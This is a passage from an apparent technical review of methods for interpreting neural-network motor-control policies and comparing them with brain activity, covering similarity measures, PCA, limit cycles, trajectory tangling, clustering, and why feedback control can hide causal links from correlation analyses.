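where λₜ is the expected number of spikes and xₜ contains the predictor's values in five neighbouring bins. They fitted a separate model for each predictor and scored it by how much more probable it made held-out spikes than a constant firing rate did.

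Pose predicted neural activity better than any other ordinary measurement of movement. The networks' activations predicted it better still in both brain regions (p < 0.001), with the best predictions coming from the decoder's first layer. They did so even though the simulated body never copied the rat perfectly, while the ordinary measurements came from the rat itself. The figures plot the advantage as log-likelihood ratios, which are good for ranking predictors but don't directly show how much of a neuron's firing each one explains.

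Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) report in *Author Correction* that a software bug had removed some spikes and caused their quality filters to reject good neurons. After they fixed it, the number of neurons rose from 1,249 to 2,654 in the striatum and from 843 to 1,177 in the motor cortex. They found similar effect sizes and reached the same conclusions with the larger sample.

The network receives the rat's upcoming movements, but this is not enough to explain its advantage. Aldarondo and colleagues included the network's inputs among the predictors, and the first decoder layer did better than these inputs. Information about upcoming movements could still contribute, because most of the neurons were also most closely related to future movement, with the average relationship in the striatum strongest about 200 milliseconds ahead.

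The way they held out data might also have given the recurrent network an unfair advantage. They divided each recording into four-second pieces and assigned these at random to training or testing, so most test pieces had training pieces close by in time. Harris's simulations showed that slow drift can still inflate prediction accuracy when data are split this way, and a recurrent network might follow drift better than momentary pose does. Networks without recurrent decoders gave similar results, which makes this less likely, but predicting whole held-out sessions would be a stricter test.

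They also compared similarity matrices. They sorted behaviour into up to 100 categories and calculated the distances between the categories' average activity patterns. To stop noise from inflating these distances, they estimated each difference twice, once from odd and once from even occurrences of the behaviours, and multiplied the two estimates. Noise in the two estimates is independent, so its contribution averages to zero. This removes much of the bias that gives random data a high CKA. The network again matched both brain regions better than the measurements of movement did, although the comparison for each region included only three animals.

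### The rival models

Networks trained on other tasks might also predict neural activity better than joint angles and forces do, so the inverse model's advantage over those measures does not show that a brain region computes inverse dynamics. Aldarondo and colleagues therefore trained two other kinds of network for comparison, a forward model and a model that predicted the body's future states from its past ones. Both had a 60-dimensional bottleneck, like the inverse model. Neither predicted the activity of single neurons more accurately than the inverse model, and both matched the neural similarity matrices less well.

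The comparison is somewhat uneven because the inverse model learned by reinforcement learning while controlling a body, whereas the other models learned from recordings of it and never controlled anything. They also received simpler inputs. Aldarondo and colleagues acknowledge that forward models trained by reinforcement might have developed different representations. An inverse model trained from recordings in the same way would show how much of the difference comes from the training method.

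Networks that imitated the rats better also had similarity matrices closer to the neural ones. In the original paper, r² for this relationship ranged from 0.44 to 0.63 when averaged across animals, and from 0.18 to 0.39 for individual animals. Architecture could account for some of the relationship, because the recurrent decoders were the best imitators. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), CKA scores grouped networks by architecture even when all had learned the same task. The relationship would be more convincing if it held among networks with the same architecture.

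Aldarondo and colleagues also trained networks on altered bodies. Some bodies had between half and twice the normal total mass, while others kept the normal total but had a relatively lighter or heavier head. Many of these networks predicted single neurons less well, and some also matched the neural similarity matrices less well. The researchers conclude that learning the dynamics of a realistic body produced the original advantage. But many of the altered bodies also imitated the rats less well, which alone could lower the predictions. Zhang and colleagues later changed the head's mass in their own version of the system and found that tracking errors stayed close to normal. Networks like theirs could help separate the effect of body mass from the effect of poor imitation.

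### Changing the structure of the network's noise

The simulated rat also allowed an experiment that no one could do in an animal. For each of the 60 numbers in its compressed code, the encoder produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the network draws the value it uses at random from that distribution. In the basic version, training adds a penalty for each number in proportion to

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

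The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and reducing σ to 0.1 raises it to about 1.8. Training therefore favours reducing noise only where doing so improves imitation.

This is similar to the minimal intervention principle in theories of motor control, which holds that a good controller corrects only the deviations that harm performance. Aldarondo and colleagues drew 50 samples of the code at each time step and measured how much the resulting actions varied. The pattern of variability depended on the behaviour, and the σ values alone were enough to identify what the rat was doing.

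Aldarondo and colleagues then changed how the noise was distributed across the 60 numbers while keeping the total the same. In one version all the numbers had equal noise, and in another the noise levels were reversed, so that the numbers that normally had the most received the least. Both changes made imitation worse and resets more frequent (p < 0.001), so the controller's performance depends on how the noise is distributed. They add that the noise itself doesn't help, since networks with more of it imitated slightly worse.

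The parallel with the brain is weaker. Aldarondo and colleagues found that the σ values and the variability of the rats' neurons had a similar structure across behaviours. But nobody can observe a neuron's variability at a single instant, so they estimated it from changes in spike counts within a one-second window, a measure they present as an approximation. It also captures changes in firing as the animal moves. Spike counts usually vary more when a neuron fires more, so some of the match could come from average activity rather than control of noise.

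### What a match with a brain can show

Similar activity doesn't guarantee the same computation. Suppose two networks control identical robots and have the same hidden layer, with one unit for a hip's current angle q and another for its target angle q*. The first network outputs q* − q, which moves the hip towards its target. The second has output weights of the opposite sign, so it outputs q − q*, which moves the hip away. CKA between their hidden layers is 1, even though the first robot walks and the second falls over.

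Conversely, two networks can compute the same function with different hidden activity. A two-layer linear network computes W₂W₁x and has hidden activity W₁x. For any invertible matrix A, replacing W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged but can alter the similarities between hidden activity patterns. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses such networks and finds that representational similarity reliably reflects their function only when some constraint forces a unique similarity matrix. Even then, two networks with the same function may match imperfectly, because different constraints can force different matrices. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that CKA has no guaranteed minimum score, even when two networks compute the same function and share the same essential features.

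*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) finds that near-perfect representational similarity implies functional similarity. This seems to support the opposite conclusion, but the paper measures function by the information a simple readout could use, and the two hip networks contain the same usable information. The result also applies as similarity approaches 1, whereas the average match between Aldarondo and colleagues' networks and the neurons was roughly 0.5 to 0.8.

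Their argument relies more on comparisons than on any single score. Joint angles, speeds and forces are linked through physics, so a neuron that tracks one will usually correlate with the others. A list of such variables also can't produce movement, whereas the inverse model can control a whole body. If the inverse model predicts neural activity better than every measured variable and networks with other functions do, that is evidence in its favour. The altered bodies offer a further test. Two different methods gave the same ranking, which strengthens the case because *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) reports that similarity measures often disagree.

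Aldarondo and colleagues acknowledge that some combination of ordinary measurements should predict neural activity equally well, because the network's activations are themselves a nonlinear combination of such measurements. They also accept that activity resembling inverse dynamics could support motor learning or another control function. Their results make a good case that these brain regions carry information related to the body's dynamics and not just its pose. The case for inverse dynamics is weaker, because they compared it with only two rival functions, and the rivals learned differently.

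Even a correct match in function would leave many details open. Zhang and colleagues point out that different combinations of torques or muscle activity can produce the same movement, so an imitating network need not use the animal's actual motor commands. They suggest recording muscle activity or the forces on the feet to narrow the possibilities. Wang-Chen and Ramdya (2026), in *The embodied brain*, add that artificial controllers often lack realistic connections and that most simulated bodies simplify muscles and sense organs. The 2024 virtual rat has no muscles and moves by torques applied at its joints.

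Researchers can test how much these comparisons reveal by applying them to a system whose computation is already known. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) does this for scores such as CKA, using a second artificial network in place of the brain. The same test could be run on the virtual rodent by treating a forward model's activations as neural recordings and comparing them with several candidate networks. If the inverse model still scored highest, its success with real neurons would be weak evidence about what those neurons compute.

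## Following activity through time: cycles, phases and clusters

Similarity matrices compare average activity, so they lose the order in which activity patterns occur. In walking, roughly the same sequence of patterns repeats with every stride. To study this sequence, an investigator can treat the activations at each time step as a point in a space with one axis per unit, so that a rollout becomes a path through the space. For the last hidden layer of the Go1 policy, this space has 128 dimensions.

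### Principal components of a layer

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which this path spreads out most. The investigator subtracts each unit's mean and computes the covariance matrix C = HᵀH/T, where H again holds the activations, here for T time steps. The first principal component is the direction v of length one that maximises vᵀCv, the variance of the activity along v. The second maximises the variance among all directions at right angles to the first, and so on. These components are the eigenvectors of C, and the eigenvalue λₖ is the variance along the kth. Plotting the activity along the first two or three components shows the path as a curve.

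For a walking robot, the curve usually closes on itself. Suppose every unit follows the stride as a sine wave with its own amplitude and timing:

hᵢ(t) = Aᵢ cos(ωt + φᵢ) = (Aᵢ cos φᵢ) cos ωt − (Aᵢ sin φᵢ) sin ωt

Every unit is then a mixture of the same two signals, cos ωt and sin ωt, so two components account for all the variance regardless of the layer's size, and the path is an ellipse. Faster rhythms in real activations bend the ellipse or fold it into a figure eight, but the path still closes if the activity repeats. This holds even if the network is untrained and has no memory. If a robot's joints move periodically, the activity of a feedforward layer that receives the joint angles has to trace a closed curve.

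A few components may also hold most of the variance because the movement is simple. Leonardis, Thanawalla and colleagues (2025), in *Massively Parallel Imitation Learning of Mouse Forelimb Musculoskeletal Reaching Dynamics*, trained a network to move a simulated mouse forelimb through recorded reaches. The first three components held 98% of the variance in the compressed code between the encoder and the decoder, and 62%, 55% and 78% in the decoder's three layers, respectively. They suggest that the network mixes information in the early layers and then collapses it into patterns suited to the muscles. But the limb has only four joint angles, and the reaches were 46 clips of 300 milliseconds each, so the activity had few ways to vary.

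A large component does not necessarily matter for movement either. *Cortical sculpting of a rhythmic motor program* reports that the dominant components of motor cortex activity in animals stepping over obstacles did not resemble motor commands. The largest followed the approach of the obstacle, and the commands were much smaller. In a control agent, too, the dominant components of activity can differ from the motor commands.

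### Limit cycles

A closed curve is a limit cycle if it is isolated, meaning that no other closed curves lie right next to it. A limit cycle is stable if the system returns to it after a small push. For example, let r be a point's distance from the centre of a circle, and let the point go round at constant speed while r changes as

dr/dt = r(1 − r²)

At r = 1 the point stays on the circle. A push out to r = 1.2 makes dr/dt about −0.53, so the point moves back in. After a push inwards, it moves back out. A frictionless pendulum also repeats its motion, but after a push it keeps swinging with a new amplitude. A plot of undisturbed walking can't distinguish these cases, so the investigator has to push the system.

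Rush and colleagues randomly changed the body velocity of their simulated ANYmal for a single time step while it walked forward at 2 metres per second. The recurrent state left its usual path and returned within one to two strides, which they take as confirmation of a stable limit cycle.

The experiment tested the network and the body together, with a single push to one robot. A feedforward policy would also pass this test, because its activations must return to normal once the body does. To find out whether the recurrent network has a limit cycle of its own, an experimenter would have to disconnect it from the body or perturb its activity directly, for instance along a principal component.

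### Trajectory tangling

Activity can also be examined for points where the path nearly meets itself while heading in different directions. Neuroscientists call this trajectory tangling and measure it as

Q(t) = max over t′ of ‖ẋₜ − ẋₜ′‖² / (‖xₜ − xₜ′‖² + ε)

Here xₜ is the activity at time t, and ẋₜ is its rate of change. Q is large when some other moment t′ has similar activity but a very different rate of change. The constant ε prevents division by zero, and Rush and colleagues set it to a tenth of the variance of x.

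On the circle (cos t, sin t), Q peaks just under 1 because points that lie close together also move in nearly the same direction. The figure eight (sin t, sin 2t) has the same variance, but it crosses itself at the centre, where Q reaches 40. If a third unit follows cos t, the two passes through the centre separate, and Q there falls to about 9. Paths that cross in a two-dimensional plot may therefore be separate in the full space. *An emerging view of neural geometry in motor cortex supports high-performance decoding* shows this in recordings from a cycling task, where the paths for forward and backward pedalling seem to cross in the two largest dimensions but lie well apart in the third.

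Low tangling makes sense for a network that generates its own rhythm. If the next state depends only on the present one, and two nearly identical states have very different futures, a little noise can switch the network from one future to the other. A network driven by its inputs doesn't have this problem because different inputs can lead similar states to different futures. *Motor cortex signals for each arm are mixed across hemispheres and neurons* reports low tangling in the motor cortex of monkeys during cycling, but not in their muscles.

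To compare their robot with published findings of this kind, Rush and colleagues recorded the agent in six conditions: walking forwards, backwards, left and right, and turning left and right while walking forwards. After scaling every unit to the same variance, they found less tangling in the recurrent state than in the joint torques. During forward walking, the recurrent state traced a nearly circular path, while the torques traced a figure eight with sharp bends. Motor cortex and muscle activity differ in the same way in monkeys.

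When monkeys switch from forward to backward cycling, the path of muscle activity reverses its rotation but the path in motor cortex doesn't. In the robot, however, both paths reversed. Tangling in the robot's recurrent state still stayed low because the paths for opposite movements were far apart. The robot and the monkeys therefore had similar tangling scores but different geometry.

Rush and colleagues also had the robot walk at seven speeds from 0.8 to 2.0 metres per second. The recurrent paths kept their elliptical shape and stretched as speed rose. To show the paths stacked by speed, they searched components 3 to 12 for the direction that best separated the average activity at the seven speeds. Such a search will always find some separation, and average activity should shift with speed anyway because the observation includes both the commanded and the actual velocity. Testing an eighth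 speed, such as 1.3 metres per second, would be more informative, because its path should lie between those for 1.2 and 1.4 if the direction represents speed.

The recurrent state may be less tangled than the torques simply because the recordings came from the LSTM's cell state, which can carry much of its previous value forward at each step. This smooths out fast changes, and smoother paths have fewer sharp bends. The cell state also has 128 dimensions to keep paths apart, while the torques have 12. An untrained LSTM of the same size, given the same observations, might also be less tangled than the torques.

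Low tangling is not always a sign of good control. Saxena, Russo and colleagues (2022) point out in *Motor cortex activity across movement speeds is predicted by network-level strategies* that when a target appears, the input should determine where the activity goes next, which briefly raises tangling. They add that somatosensory cortex and motor neurons have high tangling even though both belong to the system that produces movement. Much the same applies to a robot that someone has just shoved, because the input from the shove should determine where its activity goes next.

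### Clustering activations

An investigator can also group time steps with similar activity instead of following a continuous path. The k-means algorithm starts with k centres in activation space, assigns each time step to its nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its time steps. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The goal is to minimise the sum of squared distances from the time steps to their centres. The lowest achievable sum falls with every added cluster, so the investigator usually plots the sum against k and chooses the "knee", where the curve starts to flatten.

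Flato, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing principles of autonomous thermal soaring in windy conditions*, used this method on a simulated glider that learned to climb in a column of rising air, as vultures do. Once a second, the agent receives six values: its speed, climb rate, bank angle, angle of attack and direction of flight relative to the wind, and the wind speed. It also receives these values for the previous eight seconds. It then adjusts its bank angle and angle of attack. The network has two hidden layers of 200 units each, and Flato and colleagues joined the two layers' activations into one list of 400 numbers per time step. They used four clusters, the number at the knee of the error curve.

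In the fully trained agent, three of the four clusters corresponded to parts of the circle the glider flies. One covered flight angles from −100° to 90°, another 90° to 180°, and the third −180° to −100°, where 0° is straight into the wind and 180° is with it. The fourth appeared briefly at the start of each flight, while the agent searched for the rising air. In copies saved earlier in training, the clusters matched the flight angle less closely.

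The flight angle is one of the network's inputs, so the clusters might simply reflect it. Flato and colleagues therefore trained another agent without this input. It flew worse, but its clusters had a similar distribution over flight angle. This rules out the clusters simply copying the angle from the input, but the agent still received its ground speed, which depends on whether it is flying with or against the wind. Clustering the observations in the same way would show whether the hidden-layer clusters differ from those already present in the inputs.

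Finding four clusters also doesn't establish that the network has four distinct modes. Suppose the activity moves around a perfect circle at constant speed, so that no part of the cycle is special. The best k clusters are equal arcs, and the error that remains, as a share of the variance, is

1 − [sin(π/k) / (π/k)]²

For one to six clusters, this gives 1, 0.59, 0.32, 0.19, 0.12 and 0.09. The curve has a knee even though the circle has no natural divisions. A common rule is to choose the point farthest below the straight line joining the curve's ends, which gives four clusters when the search runs from one to ten. The glider's three circling clusters could likewise be slices of one smooth cycle. The search cluster is harder to explain this way because it occurs outside the cycle. If the circling clusters are real modes, the activity should jump at their boundaries or rarely be near them.

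### Motion phases from behaviour alone

Two studies from 2026 recovered phases of movement without using hidden activations, although both describe the phases as something the policy has acquired internally. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matsuki and Sato, 2026) studied HalfCheetah, a simulated two-dimensional runner with six motorised joints. Its feedforward policy has two hidden layers of 256 units, but the study clustered the 17-number observation, which contains the height and tilt of the body, the joint angles and the velocities.

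They recorded 5,000 time steps, used UMAP to place them on a plane, and grouped nearby points. To choose the number of clusters, they minimised the uncertainty about which cluster comes next:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log pᵢⱼ

where pᵢ is the share of time steps in cluster i and pᵢⱼ is the probability that cluster j follows. This gave ten clusters, which Yasui and colleagues call phases. The runner went through phases 0 to 5 in order, covering a landing on the front leg, a pull of the rear leg and a new take-off. From phase 5 it returned to phase 0 in 51% of cases and went on to phase 6 in 45%. The second route passed through another landing and jump before returning to phase 0.

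To explain the branch, Yasui and colleagues fitted a simpler model of the policy's actions within phase 5. The body's rotation speed affected the predicted torques more strongly when phase 6 came next, and they conclude that the policy switches which phase follows according to this rotation. But a runner that takes off leaning too far back may land differently whatever the policy does, so their evidence doesn't show whether the policy or the physics causes the switch.

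In a follow-up, *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (2026), the same researchers added the action, the next observation and the next action to the clustered data. They tested the method on HalfCheetah, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker2D, with ten seeds each. They also replaced H, because it can be low when the robot just stays in the same cluster for many steps. The new score multiplies the probability of leaving a phase by the probability of moving to its most common successor and averages the result over phases.

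This score depends heavily on how long a phase lasts. If the robot spends an average of n steps in each phase and always goes through the phases in the same order, both probabilities are 1/n and the score is 1/n². The last column of the table gives the n that would produce each score if the order never varied.

| Body | Average number of phases | Score | Steps per phase if the order were perfectly regular |
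|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7.7 | 0.846 | 1.1 |
| Ant | 10.3 | 0.462 | 1.5 |
| Walker2D | 12.3 | 0.023 | 6.6 |

Walker2D's very low score could therefore mean that its phases follow no clear order, or only that they last several time steps. HalfCheetah's high score needs the same caution. Yasui and colleagues note that each of its phases lasts about one time step, so the six-phase cycle in the first study is roughly a stride of six time steps, each labelled as a phase. Recording the same movement twice as often would probably change the number of phases.

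### What hidden activity can add

Finding phases in a feedforward policy's hidden layers adds little if behaviour alone is enough to identify them, because those layers can't contain a phase that is absent from the observation. But the layers can show which differences between observations the network preserves and which it discards. Two postures that look different might produce nearly the same activations in the last layer, which would suggest that the policy treats them as one situation. Experimenters could find such cases by clustering the observations and the activations separately, then counting how often two time steps share a cluster in one clustering but not the other. They can also change hidden activity directly, which they can't do with a description of behaviour.

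A recurrent agent can remember information that is missing from its current observation and posture. Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes*, trained recurrent networks to follow a drifting odour to its source, as flying insects do. An agent in clean air can receive the same observation whether it lost the odour a moment ago or long before, but the two situations may call for different searches. Singh and colleagues found that the recurrent activity represents head direction and the time between odour encounters. A few steps of history were enough to follow a plume with a constant direction, but the agents needed longer memories when the plume changed direction unpredictably.

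The agents' actions fell into several behaviour modules that resemble those of flying insects. In a low-dimensional view of the recurrent state, the activity during these modules formed two distinct regimes, and switching took longer in one direction than in the other. The inputs might explain part of this difference, since an agent can detect an odour in a single time step but can detect its loss only after some time without it. Comparing moments with the same recent observations but different earlier histories would show how much memory contributes.

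### Waves and rotations in smooth data

PCA can also produce waves from data that contain no rhythm. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) discusses Maxwell Shinn's demonstration that PCA gives oscillating components for smooth signals and for brief signals that differ only in timing. PCA finds the patterns that account for the most variance, and slow waves do this efficiently in smooth data.

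The random walk is the clearest example. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, derived what happens when a point takes n random steps in a space with very many dimensions. Its position along component k at step t is close to

√(2λₖ/n) · cos(πkt/n)

In a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, plotting two principal components against each other gives a smooth Lissajous curve, the kind of figure traced by combining two sine waves. The variance along component k falls roughly as 1/k², so the first three components hold about 83% of the total. That is a larger share than in any decoder layer of the network controlling the simulated mouse forelimb, so a high share of variance in a few components isn't by itself evidence of an organised computation.

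An investigator can check for this kind of wave by analysing only half of the recording. The wave along component k repeats every 2n/k steps, so halving the recording length n also halves the wave's period, whereas a real gait rhythm of 24 time steps will still take 24. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025), a study of how language-model-like networks change during training, uses another safeguard. It treats a turning point in such a plot as meaningful only because a separate measure of performance shows the same trend.

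Tests for rotation need similar care. One method, jPCA, fits the equation ẋ = Mx to the activity with the constraint Mᵀ = −M, which allows only rotation, and finds the planes in which rotation describes the data best. Dyer and Kording note that it can find rotations that don't exist. Suppose two units each produce one brief burst of activity, the second slightly later than the first. Their activities plotted against each other trace a loop, even if neither unit affects the other and nothing in the network oscillates. The rotations in the virtual rodent could have arisen in the same way, since its units peaked one after another.

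Shuffling the time steps is too weak a control here, as it was for correlations. A fairer control uses random data that preserve the recording's simpler features: its correlations across time and between units, and the similarity between conditions. The investigator applies jPCA to many such data sets and checks whether the real activity fits a rotation better than at least 95% of them. In a walking robot, the random data will also have the rhythm of the stride, so they will often rotate too. If the real activity does not pass this test, the stride is enough to explain the rotation.

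Another test is whether the pattern comes from external signals or internal dynamics. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* arranges recordings in a three-dimensional block of units, conditions and times. If the activity reflects a few external signals, every unit is a mixture of those signals, and the block is simplest along the unit dimension. If the activity follows its own internal dynamics, idealised linear models predict that the block will be simplest along the condition dimension. Visual cortex recordings fitted the first description, and motor cortex recordings fitted the second.

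Control agents could show whether this test works when a body is part of the system. A feedforward walker has no internal dynamics, so its activations should resemble those from the visual cortex. If they resemble those from the motor cortex instead, the test is detecting the dynamics of the moving body. The same result in a recurrent agent would then not show that the network generates the rhythm.

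## How feedback separates correlation from cause

The main risk discussed so far is correlation without causation. In a closed loop, a strong causal link can also leave no correlation, most likely when the agent is good at its task. For example, a robot that keeps its trunk level corrects each tilt while it is still small, so the recording contains hardly any tilt for a unit's activity to correlate with.

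### Control without correlation

Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, argues that control systems in general separate correlation from cause. A control system holds some variable near a target despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with temperature. It does this by producing output that cancels the disturbances. The output therefore mirrors the disturbances, while the controlled variable varies only by what the controller fails to correct.

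Part of the argument rests on a result about rates of change. For a signal x recorded from time a to time b,

∫ x·x′ dt = ½[x(b)² − x(a)²]

If x is bounded, the right-hand side stays below a fixed limit however long the recording lasts. Covariance is an average over time, so this quantity is divided by the duration and the covariance shrinks to zero as the recording gets longer. A bounded signal therefore has zero long-run correlation with its own rate of change, provided the correlation exists. Over any interval where the signal starts and ends at the same value, the correlation is exactly zero. The result can fail for unbounded signals such as eᵗ, which equals its own rate of change and so correlates perfectly with it.

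Kennaway gives the example of a capacitor, in which the current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage. Changes in the voltage completely determine the current, yet voltage and current don't correlate. The same can happen in a recurrent network when a unit adds up its input over time, because the input is then the rate of change of the unit's activation.

### A unit that adds up errors

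Let x be a body's sideways deviation from its path, d a gusting wind, and h a recurrent unit that senses x and pushes the body:

x′ = h + d, h′ = −100x, d = sin t

At 50 time steps per second, the unit subtracts twice the current deviation from its activation at every step. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives x″ + 100x = cos t. The motion that the wind sustains, called the forced solution, is

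x = 0.0101 cos t, h = −1.0101 sin t

Without the unit, the same wind would move the body back and forth with an amplitude of 1, so the unit removes about 99% of the deviation.

| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| h and x | Yes, in both directions | 0 |
| d and x | Yes, the wind moves the body | 0 |
| h and d | No, only by way of x | −1 |

Unit h correlates perfectly with the wind, which it does not sense, and has no correlation with its only input. An investigator who relied on correlations would wrongly conclude that h is a wind sensor.

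The result doesn't depend on specially chosen starting values. If the body and the unit both start at zero, the system also oscillates at its own higher frequency, and without friction this oscillation never dies out. The correlation between h and d is then −0.995, and the correlation between h and x is still zero.

Kennaway simulated a similar controller for 1,000 seconds with a disturbance that varied randomly over about a second. The output correlated at −0.999 with the disturbance and at 0.002 with the controlled variable. The controlled variable correlated at 0.043 with the disturbance. This correlation is small but real, although Kennaway treats it as indistinguishable from zero. When the output and the controlled variable are uncorrelated, it has to equal the ratio of the controlled variable's standard deviation to the disturbance's, which was 1/23.2, or 0.043. A better controller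 would bring the correlation closer to zero.

Measuring most of the disturbance doesn't help much. In another of Kennaway's simulations, the controlled variable was exactly the sum of the output and the disturbance, but an observer could measure only 90% of the disturbance's variance. The output plus the measured part correlated with the controlled variable at 0.13, because the unmeasured part varied about seven times as much as the controlled variable.

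A feedforward unit can't add up errors over time, but its output can still be almost uncorrelated with its inputs. Kennaway gave one controller a moving target and made its output proportional to the target minus the controlled variable. The output was computed from only these two variables, yet its correlation was 0.034 with the target and −0.041 with the controlled variable. A unit in the Go1 policy that computes the commanded velocity minus the actual velocity could also show almost no correlation with either one when the command varies and the robot follows it well.

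With a complete log, an investigator can solve both puzzles. The change in h from one time step to the next correlates perfectly with x, and a regression on both the target and the controlled variable recovers the subtraction. But the investigator has to guess the right form of the computation, and the method can also fail when several inputs overlap, as in the three-unit example. Kennaway wrote his controllers by hand, so an investigator has to check each trained policy for such units.

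### What a lag scan recovers

Scanning across lags does reveal a relationship in the example. The correlation between h now and x after k seconds is sin k. The unit therefore has a correlation of −1 with the deviation 1.57 seconds (about 79 time steps) earlier and +1 with the deviation 1.57 seconds later.

The scan therefore shows that h and x are related, but the best lag is misleading, as it often is in rhythmic recordings. The unit responds to x immediately, and the 1.57 seconds is a quarter of the wind's cycle. If the wind gusted twice as often, the best lag would halve, even though the network had not changed.

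Real disturbances are usually broadband, which means that they mix many frequencies. A quarter of a cycle is a different delay for each frequency, so no single lag lines them all up. If ρ(k) is the autocorrelation of h at lag k, the correlation between h and the later x is

r(k) = −ρ′(k) / √(−ρ″(0))

For a smoothly varying h with a bell-shaped autocorrelation, the highest correlation between x and h at any lag is 0.61. If h looks like white noise smoothed first over 1 second and then over 0.05 seconds, the highest correlation is 0.19, even though x still determines every change in h. A correlation that weak is easy to miss when searching across hundreds of units and dozens of lags.

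Kennaway reports that comparing lagged signals made little difference in his simulations. However, the delays he considered had to be shorter than about a hundredth of a second to keep the system stable, while the disturbance varied over a full second. Longer lags would have revealed more. His more worrying point is that if successive samples lie further apart than the time over which the signals stay correlated with themselves, the relationship disappears from every statistical measure, not just Pearson's r.

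### What the body contributes

Feedback also makes it hard to tell how much of a movement the network produces. When a hip swings a leg forward, the shin's inertia alone can bend the knee, and the ground stops the foot on landing. Units that receive the knee angle or the contact signal will follow these events closely, whether or not they help cause them.

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, showed how far a body can get with very little control. They replaced the policy with one sine wave per joint:

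q(t) = a·sin(θ(t) + φ) + b

Here q is the joint's target angle, and θ advances at one speed during the swing and another during stance. The sine waves used no sensor readings, so the researchers could have computed every target before the robot moved. With about a dozen adjustable numbers, the sine waves moved five standard simulated bodies about as well as PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, but not as well as SAC, a stronger one. They also made a real four-legged robot with springs in its joints walk at 0.36 metres per second.

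The sine waves kept working when sensors failed but performed worse under random pushes. Sensory activity in a trained policy may therefore accompany a rhythm that would continue without it during undisturbed walking, and may become important after a push. The experiment doesn't show that trained policies work like sine waves. It also didn't remove all feedback, because a simple controller at each joint still turned the target angles into torques.

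An agent can be sensitive to a sensor that its task doesn't require. When Raffin and colleagues added noise to one sensor, the SAC agents soon performed much worse, but agents trained with this noise learned to ignore the sensor and still did well. Units that relay such a sensor's signal can therefore affect the action without helping the robot walk.

An experimenter can estimate the body's share in a particular agent by disconnecting the policy and replaying its recorded actions from a slightly different starting posture. The posture has to differ because a simulator that starts from the identical state reproduces the movement whatever its cause. If the body still settles into its normal gait, its mechanics and joint controllers are enough to correct the difference. If it falls, the policy was probably making the correction.

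Passive correction also produces different correlations from active control. Kennaway gives the example of a ball in a bowl. When someone pushes the ball slowly, its position and the force returning it to the centre are both proportional to the push, so all three correlate. A passive system like this can therefore be easier to detect from correlations than an active controller.

### How rare are such cases?

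Many methods for inferring causes from recordings assume faithfulness, the principle that causally connected variables are also statistically dependent. The standard defence is that two variables connected by two causal routes would be independent only if the routes cancelled exactly, which has zero probability if the strengths of the routes follow a continuous joint distribution.

Zhang and Spirtes, in *Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference*, set out this defence but doubt that it covers systems like thermostats, where they consider violations "fairly common rather than rare". Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, argues that mechanisms that evolved to maintain an equilibrium are very likely to violate faithfulness, and that near-violations cause the same problems. Reinforcement learning probably selects for cancellation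 too, because a robot usually earns more reward when its actions offset disturbances. Blom and Mooij (2021), in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*, find that misleading patterns of dependence are common in systems that return to their original state after a lasting change, and that these patterns can make causal-discovery algorithms draw arrows in the wrong direction.

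Researchers disagree more about how much harm this does. Zhang and Spirtes argue that the violation in their thermostat example is detectable, because no causal graph fits the resulting pattern of independences. Kennaway replies that data from his control systems do fit a graph, but the wrong one. In the wind example, simultaneous recordings fit a graph that links h to d and leaves x unconnected. Taking time into account makes the two positions easier to reconcile, because Zhang and Spirtes follow the furnace and the temperature through successive moments, whereas Kennaway's correlations mostly compare values at the same moment. An agent's log supports analysis across successive moments, which is more informative.

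Weinberger (2023), in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference*, agrees that such violations are widespread but considers them harmless if the causal model matches the time scale. x changes h from one time step to the next, but over several minutes a brief gust has no effect on the body's final position, so a slow model that omits this link is correct. This is a good reason to choose the time scale before looking for causes, but it doesn't help an investigator who has only zero-lag correlations.

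The dependence between two variables can also fade without a controller. *When Dependence Disappears* discusses systems in which one variable's effect on another changes sign as the system moves through a cycle, so the effects nearly cancel in the long-run average. A unit that speeds the body up in early stance and slows it down in late stance would show little correlation with speed over whole strides. Analysing each gait phase separately would reveal both effects.

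In *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) also think control systems make cancellation very likely in practice. They conclude that researchers should use interventions to test whether a causal link exists, not just to determine its direction after a statistical test has found it. Their method requires an intervention to have a detectable effect on variables it reaches by a single route, but not on those it reaches by several. An intervention on a unit in a policy's last hidden layer reaches the action at the same time step by a single route, because the body has had no time to compensate.

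### Disturb, replay, then close the loop

In the first experiment, the experimenter chooses and records the disturbances. Suppose an action follows a = −2x + n, where n is exploration noise, and the body follows x = a + m, where m is an outside push. If n and m have equal variance, regressing a on x gives a slope of −0.5 instead of −2. If n has twice the standard deviation of m, the slope is +0.4, which has the wrong sign. When m is known, dividing the action's covariance with m by the body's covariance with m gives exactly −2.

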